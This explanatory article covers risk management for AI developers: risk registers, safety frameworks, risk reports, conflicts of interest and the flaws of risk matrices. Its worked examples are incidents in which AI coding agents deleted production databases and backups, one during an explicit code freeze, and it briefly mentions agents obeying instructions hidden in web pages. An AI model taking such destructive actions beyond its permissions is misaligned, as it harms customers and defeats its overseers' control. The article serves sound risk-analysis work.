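# Risk management for AI developers: risk registers, independent review and conflicts of interest

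## What risk management means for an AI developer

Risk management means working out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, and what to do about it. Frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable available, began publishing formal risk management policies in 2023. The harms they consider range from ordinary software faults to help with building biological weapons. Usually the company that builds a model also estimates its danger and decides whether to release it.

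The vocabulary of risk management is older than the AI industry. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a list of risk terms, ISO 31073, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted in full as *Risk Management* (2022). A coding agent is a good example for explaining the terms that matter here. It is an AI model that writes software and runs commands on a customer's computers, so it can delete the customer's files.

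### The basic terms

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with the backups. It did so with a single call to the cloud provider Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

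A *hazard* is a source of potential harm. Here the hazard is the agent's ability to delete files, which exists even if nothing ever goes wrong.

Standards define *risk* in two ways. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects. Under this definition, a late product launch is a risk to the developer, just as a deleted database is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for safety standards, which ties risk to the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the second meaning for frontier AI. That seems right for release decisions, because the broader meaning lets a company weigh its own lost sales against a customer's lost files as if both losses fell on the same party.

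*Likelihood* is the chance of something happening. ISO lets an assessor measure or judge it, and state it in numbers or words. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, from the loss of an afternoon's work to the loss of all a firm's bookings.

A *control* is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Requiring an agent to ask before it deletes anything makes deletions rarer, while keeping a backup makes them less harmful. A backup helped Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, when a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of his course platform. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, as TechRepublic reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. PocketOS had weaker controls when an agent running Claude wiped its database. Its founder, Jer Crane, pointed out that Railway let one call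 wipe a storage volume without any confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The agent could also reach across environments because its access tokens carried broad permissions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

An instruction to the agent is also a control, though a weak one. Fortune (2025) described how an agent from Replit wiped a live database containing data on more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. In a note to its definition of a control, ISO says that controls do not always have the effect that people intend or assume.

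*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once controls are in place. ISO notes that it can include risks nobody has identified. *Risk tolerance* is the readiness to bear residual risk to achieve one's objectives.

The expected loss is the number of incidents multiplied by the hours lost in each. As an invented example, suppose customers run the agent 200,000 times a month, one run in 100,000 deletes something important, and each deletion loses 40 hours of work. Suppose also that a confirmation step stops nine deletions in ten, and a separate backup cuts the loss per deletion to two hours.

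| Controls in place | Incidents per month | Hours lost per incident | Expected hours lost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Confirmation step | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| Separate backup | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Both, but the backup shares a volume with the live data | 0.2 | 40 | 8 |

A developer that tolerates five lost hours a month could ship with separate backups as its only safeguard. The last row shows the fault that PocketOS's backups had. If nobody checks where the backups are stored, the developer will believe the residual risk is 0.4 hours when it is twenty times that.

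The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed. In this example, eight hours a month means one customer losing a full working week every five months. The developer may find that tolerable across a million runs, but the customer had no part in choosing the figure. ISO's definition of tolerance covers both the organisation and other interested parties, who may disagree about what is tolerable.

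### The cycle in ISO 31000

ISO's general procedure for managing risk is a separate standard, ISO 31000, written for organisations of any kind. It offers only guidance and cannot be used for certification, according to ISO's page for *Risk management* (2018), so when a developer says it follows ISO 31000, no auditor has certified that claim.

Under ISO (2018), the organisation sets its scope and criteria before the cycle begins, including how much risk of each type it may take. One criterion for the coding agent might be that no customer loses files that the developer cannot restore within a day. Setting criteria first matters because a team that has already seen its test results will be tempted to write a criterion that the results satisfy.

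The team then *identifies* risks by listing the ways files could disappear. The agent might misread a clean-up task, mistake the live system for a test copy, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. ISO wants organisations to include risks whose sources they do not control. Railway's backup arrangement would therefore belong on a coding-agent company's list, even though another company built it.

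*Analysing* a risk means working out its likelihood and severity and how well the existing controls perform. The team might run the coding agent thousands of times on a copy of a customer's system, count the deletions, and then try to restore the files. Tests like this mostly aren't feasible for the gravest AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, observes that nuclear engineers can often work from historical rates of component failure, whereas estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative and any numbers often come from consulting experts. A general-purpose model also lacks the single, clearly defined use that nuclear power has. AI developers also have to account for deliberate misuse more than aviation safety engineers usually do.

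*Evaluation* means comparing the result with the criteria. The team may then decide to do nothing more, keep the present controls, study the risk further, look for new treatments, or reconsider the objective, an option that is easy to forget when a launch date is near.

Then comes *treatment*. ISO's main options look like this for the agent:

- avoid the risk by not selling an agent that works on live systems;
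- remove the source by taking away its permission to delete;
- change the likelihood with a confirmation step;
- change the consequences with separate backups;
- share the risk through insurance or contract terms;
- retain the risk by an informed decision.

Transferring or accepting the risk leaves the customer's files as exposed as before. Ziosi and colleagues don't count either as mitigation because neither reduces harm. Treatment can also create new risks. If the agent asks for confirmation forty times a day, users will start approving requests without reading them. ISO therefore has the organisation assess each treatment after putting it in place, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and treat it again if it isn't.

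*Monitoring* continues after release, since a new model version, a new tool or an accident at another company can make an earlier risk estimate wrong. ISO acknowledges that presenting the process as a sequence simplifies it, and that "in practice it is iterative". A team that reads about the accident at PocketOS, for example, should return to risk identification the same week.

### Four documents and how they connect

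A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tracks, what level of risk requires it to act, and what it will then do. The Frontier Model Forum describes the target as catastrophic harm, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. A customer's deleted database falls far below that threshold, so a safety framework won't cover it. The weakness that led an agent to delete the database can matter more when the agent works inside an AI company. The sabotage section of Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) allows for models that do great damage through "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", as well as through dangerous goals.

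Frameworks typically contain two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a capability threshold when it can do something hazardous, such as give real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and the developer must then assess it more closely or add safeguards. The second kind limits residual risk, which is the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and determines whether the developer may deploy the model or train it further.

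The *risk register* is a working record that lists each identified risk with an estimate, controls, an owner and a status. It breaks the framework's broad categories into separate entries, each with someone responsible for it, and can include everyday risks that the framework leaves out. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must compile a similar list of identified systemic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

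A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports the evaluations the company ran before deployment. It also relies on an earlier assessment of another Anthropic model, Fable 5. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend), and it judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall.

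A *risk report* is a written argument, with evidence, about how much risk a developer's models pose at a given date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, requires one every three to six months. Each report must cover all publicly deployed models and the riskier internal ones, analyse the risk that remains after controls, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The February report drew much of its material on capabilities from system cards and added an account of the controls. It rated the risk of sabotage by AI models "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty about the latter.

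The framework determines what goes into the register, and testers use the register to decide what to look for. The developer publishes the test results in the system card and combines them into a judgement in the risk report. The results then inform revisions to the framework. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two capability thresholds that the company had changed since February. If no one puts a risk in the framework or the register, testers have no particular reason to look for it, and the risk report can be reassuring simply because it leaves that risk out.

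### From voluntary frameworks to law

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The British government also encouraged this approach. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), issued days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, described thresholds fixed in advance, mitigations agreed for each, and an assessment of residual risk afterwards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025. Law followed from 2025, with the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis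 by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, both of these and New York's RAISE Act drew on what companies had already written.

The frameworks differ considerably in what they commit a company to. METR found that nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that frameworks were fuller than before but had "weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority to decide.

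Companies can rewrite their own risk management frameworks. Anthropic's has gone through nine versions in under three years. Until February 2026, the company promised to reduce its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It then replaced that promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow. That may well be right, but a company under competitive pressure still revised its own statement of how much risk it would tolerate.

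### The developer's knowledge and the developer's interest

A developer knows its model better than anyone else does because it has the training records, the logs of internal use and the models it hasn't released. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August report, it relied on a private version and extensive non-public data that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, as it explains in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

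The developer also gains most from a release. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market launch on 19 November 2026 raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Under the company's framework, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that follow from it.

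Developers do sometimes decide against their immediate commercial interest. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, eleven days after the launch, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But that too was the company's own decision, and a company that makes such decisions itself has a conflict of interest because they affect its revenue. An outsider who made them instead would know less about the model and would depend on the company for most of the evidence.

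## What a risk register for an AI system should contain

ISO defines a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". It is usually a table with one row per risk, and staff keep revising each row for as long as the risk exists. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes the ISO definition and a template for a register. NIST designed the template for cybersecurity, but most of it also suits AI.

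### Four documents that resemble a register

A list of general risk types, such as "misuse" or "data loss", is a good starting point, but its entries apply to every developer and don't describe any one developer's situation. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers work through published lists, leave out a risk only when scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and write down their reasons. NIST lets a company set a minimum exposure (likelihood combined with impact) below which risks can stay off the register. The stricter rule seems better for a frontier developer. A minimum could exclude rare catastrophes, whose likelihood the developer has the least evidence about, and writing one line of reasons for each omission takes little time.

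An incident log records harm that has already happened. The deletion of PocketOS's database belongs in the log of every company whose product played a part. The matching register entry describes the risk of another such deletion, which may happen differently. NIST advises companies to consider events at similar organisations when they build a register, so a developer with an empty incident log still has risks to consider after another company's accident.

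A model registry differs from a risk register in that a government keeps it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposed national databases in which developers would enter each qualifying model before public deployment, then confirm or update the details twice a year. The details would include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, its training data and the results of the developer's own tests. A regulator could use the registry to find out which models exist and which company is responsible for each, but not who inside the company is responsible for stopping an agent from deleting databases.

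A risk report has to persuade a reader, and the register is the working record behind it. Staff should fill in the register first, because if they start with the report, they will tend to list only the risks it already deals with.

### The fields that any register needs

NIST's risk register template has twelve columns. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer, one-page form for a single risk, called the *risk detail record*. An AI developer needs fields from both.

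The *identifier* is a number. Without one, an engineer who closes "the deletion risk" may close the wrong one if the register lists several. A company shouldn't reuse the numbers, because NIST recommends archiving risks that no longer matter and checking the archive for any that have come back.

Many organisations write *risk scenarios* incorrectly, according to NIST. A complete scenario covers the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that let the event happen, the things it affects and the expected result. "I'm worried about floods" is too vague to analyse. In NIST's improved version, a hurricane causes a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages critical file servers and costs the business revenue. "The agent may behave unsafely" is also too vague. A tester can try to reproduce a more specific scenario, such as "The agent mistakes the live database for a test copy and deletes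 it, and the customer can't take orders".

Some scenarios are easy to miss because nothing visible happens. ISO's *Risk management — Vocabulary* (2021), the final draft of its list of risk terms, counts the absence of something expected as an event, so a nightly backup that never runs should have an entry. Combinations of risks are also easy to miss. In NIST's example, a company with separate entries for a website outage and a help desk outage may need a third for both at once. A coding-agent company might likewise add an entry for a deletion during a cloud provider outage, when nobody can restore anything.

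The *cause* needs its own field because most controls work on only some causes. An agent might delete a live database because the live and test systems have nearly identical names, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page. Clearer names prevent mix-ups but do nothing about hidden instructions. A team that records only the deletion may rename the systems and believe it has finished. Quinn and colleagues' form has separate boxes for the source of a threat, the route it takes and the weakness that lets it through. The source box also prompts the assessor to consider whether the harm was intended, as it was by the attacker but not by the agent that confused two names.

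Neither NIST's template nor the detail record has a separate field for the people affected. In the detail record, the assessor enters the impact in dollars. If an agent deletes a clinic's appointments, the developer might enter only the refund it owes the clinic and leave out the patients who miss treatment. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) is more helpful. This standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, usually known by its number, 23894, adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It warns that using AI can bring in additional stakeholders and advises organisations to talk to varied groups inside and outside the company. If the register names the affected people, the assessor also knows whom to consult.

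*Likelihood* and *severity* need units and a period. "Unlikely" could mean once in a million runs, which is every five months at 200,000 runs a month, or it could mean once a decade. NIST recommends one time frame for the whole register so that staff can compare entries. A register needs both fields because ranking by severity alone always puts the worst imaginable outcome first, while ranking by likelihood alone puts the most common nuisance first. It should also record them separately, since their product alone could rank a frequent minor loss level with a rare one that ruins a business. Severity should include knock-on losses, such as customers who leave or penalties under a contract, because NIST warns that omitting them understates the total and leads a company to choose the wrong response.

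*Existing controls* and *residual risk* belong together. NIST's estimates take account of planned controls as well as existing ones, so a reader can't tell from a single likelihood figure whether the company has built the safeguard yet. Quinn and colleagues' form has separate boxes for likelihood and impact before controls, the values the company expects after controls, and the values it measures once the controls are running. For the coding agent whose backups shared a volume with the live data, the expected loss would be 0.4 hours a month and the measured loss eight hours. Someone would have to try restoring a database to find that out, and the empty boxes for measured values are a reminder to do it.

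NIST's list of risk register columns doesn't include one for residual risk, although NIST tells readers to fill one in. A developer should add that column and record its own risk tolerance alongside. Without the tolerance, readers can see how much risk remains but not whether the developer considers it acceptable.

The *response* is the company's decision about the risk. NIST offers four choices: accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid. The entry also needs the specific action and its cost, since "mitigate" alone doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. NIST expects the company to keep measuring the risks it accepts in case they grow beyond tolerance.

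An *owner*, under ISO's definition, has both the accountability and the authority to manage the risk. Companies can easily assign accountability without authority. An engineer who can't delay a release or withdraw a permission will be blamed for an accident they had no means of preventing. If an entry belongs to "the safety team", each member can assume that a colleague is handling it. Preferably, someone other than the owner should assess the risk, because people tend to judge their own work leniently.

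The *status* records whether a control is proposed, under construction or in operation. Without it, readers can mistake a planned control for a working one. Developers should close an entry only when they have evidence, and NIST suggests documenting how events made the risk irrelevant or how controls have kept it low over time. The *review date* is when the estimate expires. NIST's general guidance on AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), also covers review, and NIST's comparison of that framework with a later ISO/IEC standard includes the provision that organisations decide how often to review. If an entry has no date, an estimate for a model the company retired a year ago can remain in force by default.

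NIST also allows a company to record opportunities, such as extra revenue, either in the same register as threats or in a separate one. A separate register is better for release decisions because the gain from an early launch can't then offset a customer's loss in the same column.

### The fields that AI adds

Software also changes, but ISO/IEC 23894 gives reasons why AI needs closer attention. Developers keep training and refining their systems, some systems adapt by themselves, and customers' expectations and the law can change quickly. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023), sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assessing risks, assessing each system's impact and planning changes. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged in March 2026, and companies can be certified under it. As Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements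 Explained* points out, companies must compare their chosen controls with a list in the standard to make sure they haven't omitted a necessary one. An auditor can make that comparison from a register with a proper controls field. The certificate covers the management system, though, so a certified company's register can still contain wrong numbers.

The first addition is the *exact model version and configuration*, including the standing instructions, tools and permissions. An agent that can only read files can't delete a database, however badly it reasons, so a risk estimate for one configuration may be useless for another. If the entry lists only "the coding agent", a salesperson can mistakenly quote last spring's test result for this autumn's product.

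The *place of use* should include internal deployment. A developer's own engineers often have a new model weeks before customers do, and they may run it with wider permissions and fewer checks. McKernon and colleagues' registry would not cover this period, since developers would register a model only before public deployment. A risk register will not cover it either if staff don't open the entry until they start preparing the launch.

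A *capability threshold* connects the register entry to the developer's safety framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with ISO's risk standards and found that the frameworks often didn't state explicitly how test results translate into severity and likelihood. A reader may therefore learn that a model has crossed a threshold without learning how much more dangerous it is.

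Campos and colleagues propose a way to make the connection explicit. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, for example a chance of at most 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a *key risk indicator*, a measurable stand-in for the risk, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, and a *key control indicator*, which measures how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold. If they can't, development stops until they can.

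Once the developer has set the tolerance and the risk threshold, it can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. Without any controls, customers would lose 80 hours of work a month to the coding agent, and the developer tolerates a loss of five. If a confirmation step is the only safeguard, it must prevent at least 1 − 5/80, or 93.75%, of the losses. A step that stops nine deletions in ten would still leave eight hours lost. The developer could also start with a safeguard that stops 90% of losses and calculate that it can tolerate an agent that would lose customers 50 hours a month without it. Campos and colleagues expect developers to use this second calculation more, because few safeguards exist against the gravest AI risks, which leaves the model's capability as the main thing to adjust.

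The scheme works well for deletions, which a tester can count. For a biological weapon, linking a test score to a number of deaths takes a long chain of expert guesses, so the if-then pair can look far more exact than those guesses are.

That is one reason to record the *evidence and its weaknesses*. An assessor should note what the tests measured, on which version, how many times, and what they could not show. Quinn and colleagues' form has a box for the source of the information, but an assessor could fill it with only "internal testing". A useful entry would add that the test systems were tidier than customers' real ones, or that the team had only a week. Without such notes, readers can't tell a hurried guess from a measurement when both appear as numbers in a table.

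*Assumptions that would void the entry* are statements that, if false, make the estimate meaningless rather than slightly wrong. Campos and colleagues mention an example in which a developer judges that a model can't help with biological weapons because it never learned the relevant facts in training. If a new version accepts much longer inputs, users can supply those facts themselves, and the developer's reasoning no longer holds even though the training data hasn't changed. An assessor who had written down "the model has no other source for this knowledge" would know which entry to reopen.

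Each entry should also list *events that force a new assessment*, whatever the review date. Besides new models, new tools and accidents elsewhere, these might include a jump in usage or a failed assumption. NIST distinguishes measurements made after the fact, such as an audit after a breach, from ones that give warning. For the agent, a useful warning sign would be the share of users who approve a deletion within a second of seeing the request. If that share rises, the confirmation step is failing, even if nobody has lost a file yet.

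The last addition is *recorded dissent*. Neither NIST's template nor the detail record has a field for it, although NIST warns against groupthink and recommends letting staff report risks without fear of reprisal. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of a serious accident at 1% and another at 30%. An entry of "about 15%" would match neither view and would hide the most useful information, that two people who know the system disagree. The entry should give both figures and the reasons for them, so that a reviewer a year later can see who was closer.

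### One entry, before and after a model update

The entry below, the company and the figures are all invented. The coding agent starts with the two controls from the earlier example. The second column shows the same entry after the company replaces the model.

| Field | 2 March 2026, model 3.1 | 4 May 2026, model 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-014 | R-014 |
| Risk scenario | While clearing storage, the agent takes a customer's live database for a test copy and deletes it. The customer can't take orders until someone restores the data. | Same, but the agent may also delete the database through a script it has written |
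| People affected | The customer's staff, and buyers whose orders vanish | Same |
| Cause | Live and test systems have similar names, and the agent's access token opens both | Same; scripts also bypass the confirmation step |
| Model and configuration | Model 3.1, instruction set 12, command line, permission to delete | Model 3.2, instruction set 13, command line, permission to delete, scripts |
| Place of use | Customers' live servers. R-015 covers the company's own engineers. | Same. Engineers have used 3.2 internally since 23 March. |
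| Likelihood before controls | 1 run in 100,000, or 2 deletions a month at 200,000 runs | 1 run in 150,000, or 4 deletions a month at 600,000 runs |
| Severity before controls | 40 hours of work per deletion | 40 hours |
| Existing controls | Confirmation step stops 90% of deletions; separate backups cut the loss to 2 hours | Confirmation step stops 50%; a quarter of customers have backups on the live volume, so the average loss is 11.5 hours |
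| Residual risk (tolerance: 5 hours a month) | 0.2 deletions × 2 hours = 0.4 hours a month | 2 deletions × 11.5 hours = 23 hours a month |
| Thresholds | No capability threshold applies. Above 2.5 attempted deletions a month, the confirmation step must keep losses within tolerance. | 4 attempts a month. The step must now stop 89% and stops 50%. |
| Evidence and weaknesses | 3 deletions in 300,000 test runs; the step stopped 36 of 40 staged deletions; one successful restore. Test systems were tidier than real ones. | 2 deletions in 300,000 test runs; the step stopped 20 of 40; 50 of 200 customers in a survey had exposed backups. The deletion counts are too small to show that 3.2 is safer. |
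| Assumptions | All backups are on separate storage. The agent deletes only by direct command. | Both have failed. New assumption: customers can't give the permission back to the agent themselves. |
| Events that force reassessment | Release of a new model; more than 250,000 runs a month; a failed restore; a similar accident elsewhere | Same, with "first internal use" in place of "release" |
| Dissent | A support engineer thinks a tenth of customers keep backups on the live volume | The survey found more than the engineer feared. The head of sales thinks the new response is unfair to customers with sound backups. |
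| Response | Mitigate with both controls and accept the rest | Avoid for now: remove 3.2's permission to delete on live systems |
| Owner | P. Lindqvist, head of agent operations, who can withdraw permissions | Same |
| Status | Accepted | Open, above tolerance |
| Next review | 1 June 2026 | 18 May 2026 |

The residual risk is more than fifty times higher because usage tripled, Model 3.2 bypassed a control designed for direct commands, and a survey showed that many of the backups were useless. A company that compared only the two models might have announced a safety improvement, since Model 3.2 made fewer deletions per run in testing.

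The exposed backups may be an old problem. If a quarter of customers already had them in March, the true residual risk then was 2.3 hours a month, which is nearly six times the figure in the register but still within tolerance. The support engineer's objection gave the company a reason to commission the survey.

The entry also shows the owner what each repair would achieve. Moving the exposed backups would reduce the loss to four hours a month, and restoring the confirmation step to 90% would reduce it to 4.6. Either repair alone would only narrowly meet the tolerance, and the deletion rate is estimated from two events in a test. Both repairs together would reduce the loss to 0.8 hours a month, which would stay within the tolerance even if the deletion rate were six times the estimate.

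The March entry's original trigger for reassessment was the release of a new model, so the company's engineers used 3.2 for six weeks before anyone reassessed the risk. This flaw became apparent only in May, and the new trigger corrects it.

### How much of this developers publish

Registers are mostly internal documents. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta describe disclosures such as model cards, the reasons for deployment decisions, and some information about capability tests and safeguards, but none of these is a register. Each company also decides how much detail to give. OpenAI's framework, for instance, allows it to redact or summarise information to protect its security or intellectual property.

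An outsider can reconstruct part of a register from what developers publish. System cards give the model version and much of the evidence. Anthropic's risk reports add scenarios, controls and a verbal rating of the remaining risk. Frameworks contain the thresholds and identify who is responsible for risk overall, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. These documents are less useful for finding out who owns a particular risk or whether anyone disagreed with the estimate. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a regular schedule, so each report has, in effect, an expiry date, but the same date applies to every risk in it.

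A published rating is also hard to use without a risk tolerance to compare it with. Campos and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance in the form they recommend, which includes a probability. Developers instead set their tolerance implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and most outsiders can't work out what it is.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a register. Signatories must list systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), write scenarios for them, and report the results to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may see much that the public doesn't.

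Developers have good reason to keep parts of a risk register secret. An entry on biological weapons that names the weakest safeguard, for example, would help anyone planning to get past it. But a developer could publish how many entries the register has, how many exceed its risk tolerance and how many are past their review date without helping an attacker.

### Whether a register is more than paperwork

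Staff can easily fill in a register without thinking about the risks. They copy last year's rows, rate everything "medium", write "ongoing monitoring" under response and show the result to an auditor. Entry R-014 would look just as complete if nobody had run any tests. The extra fields could make this worse, since a busy team may think less about each field when there are twenty than when there are five.

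Even so, an outsider can check several of the fields without any knowledge of AI. An auditor can ask P. Lindqvist whether she has ever withdrawn a permission, and what happened when she tried. The auditor can compare the dates of model releases and reassessments to see whether the triggers worked, and can check whether each accident in the incident log was in the register the day before it happened. This last check requires the company to keep old versions of the register, which it should do anyway, because otherwise someone can improve an estimate after the event.

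Software can do some of the checking. NIST (2020) published machine-readable formats for both the register and the detail record, so a simple program can find entries with no owner or a lapsed date. A developer could also block the release of a new model until someone has reassessed every entry the release affects.

A risk's owner can review it on time every quarter and still renew a bad estimate, and an owner who dislikes reassessments can write triggers for them that never apply. Estimates that stay the same through several model versions are therefore suspect. An auditor can establish in an afternoon that a company has missed its own deadlines, but to judge whether an estimate such as one run in 150,000 is right, the auditor has to examine how the assessor arrived at it.

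## How to estimate and rank the risks in a register

Once each entry in a register has a likelihood and a severity, the developer has to decide which risks to deal with first. Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In the five-by-five version, an assessor scores both from 1 to 5 and multiplies the scores. The risks with the highest products get attention first.

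### How a five-by-five matrix misranks risks

A company might set its scales like this:

| Score | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5% | Under $500,000 |
| 2 | 5% to 10% | $500,000 to $5 million |
| 3 | 10% to 25% | $5 million to $50 million |
| 4 | 25% to 50% | $50 million to $500 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $500 million |

Suppose Risk A is a 2% chance each year of losing $1 billion, and Risk B is a 30% chance each year of losing $10 million. Multiplying the likelihood and impact scores gives 1 × 5 = 5 for A and 4 × 3 = 12 for B, so the company works on B first. But A's expected loss is $20 million a year, nearly seven times B's $3 million.

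The mistake comes from multiplying ranks as if they were amounts. A's loss is a hundred times B's, but its severity score is less than twice as high. B is fifteen times as likely as A, and its likelihood score is four times as high. The scales therefore shrink the difference in severity much more than the difference in likelihood. The end bands are also open-ended, so a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 billion and a 4% chance of losing $100 billion both score 5, although the expected losses are $10,000 and $4 billion a year.

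*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that these faults are general. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because sorting uncertain consequences into categories takes subjective judgement. Most seriously, when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", meaning that its rankings are worse than random ones.

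A two-by-two matrix shows how that can happen. Let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything under 0.5 counting as low, and suppose the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales gets a low rating, and its true risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 gets a medium rating, but its true risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, the matrix misranks every pair of one low-rated and one medium-rated hazard, while random guessing would rank half of them correctly on average.

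Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, note that frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, because people work hardest to make the worst accidents rare. They tested Cox's argument on twelve infection hazards in Canadian blood transfusions, where this correlation was strong (−0.81). The matrix correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, but risks within the "low" category differed by a factor of a thousand. They could reproduce the ranking reversal only by adding hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

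Their scales probably helped, because each step was roughly tenfold. When likelihood and severity both rise in tenfold steps, an assessor can add the two scores instead of multiplying them, and the sum will roughly track the expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing the scores with ranges of values and probability distributions. A developer that keeps the underlying estimates in its register can still draw the coloured grid for a board meeting, as long as nobody uses the colours to set priorities.

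### Calculating residual risk

Developers can also use the quantities themselves to work out what a safeguard achieves. Suppose people try to misuse a model 200 times a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, which leaves about an 18% chance of at least one success. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that each attempt succeeds.

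| Situation | Attempts | Attempts that get past the safeguard | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200 | 200 | 18% |
| Safeguard stops 90% | 200 | 20 | 2% |
| Same safeguard, attackers try ten times as often | 2,000 | 200 | 18% |

In the last row, the attackers cancel out the safeguard by trying more often. To bring the risk back to 2%, the developer would need a safeguard that stops 99% of attempts. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the register, next to the safeguard's success rate.

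The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. But real attackers share what works, and if someone posts a successful method online, later attempts will succeed far more often than 0.1% of the time. Or suppose that every attempt relies on the same flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance that the flaw exists. Then there is a 0.1% chance that all 200 attempts succeed, and otherwise none do. The expected number of successes is 0.2 in both cases, but a register that records only the chance of at least one success would make the shared flaw look about 180 times safer than independent attempts.

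A tester can check some of these inputs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. That is practical for prompts that try to get past a filter, but not for events such as epidemics, which testers can't run as trials.

### Estimating risks with no track record

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate how often rare accidents will happen by breaking them into steps. An *event tree* starts with one event and traces what could follow. In May, the coding agent in entry R-014 was attempting four wrongful deletions a month. The confirmation step missed half of them, and a quarter of customers had no separate backup. Multiplying these gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5 a month, so on average one customer every two months loses a database and has no separate backup.

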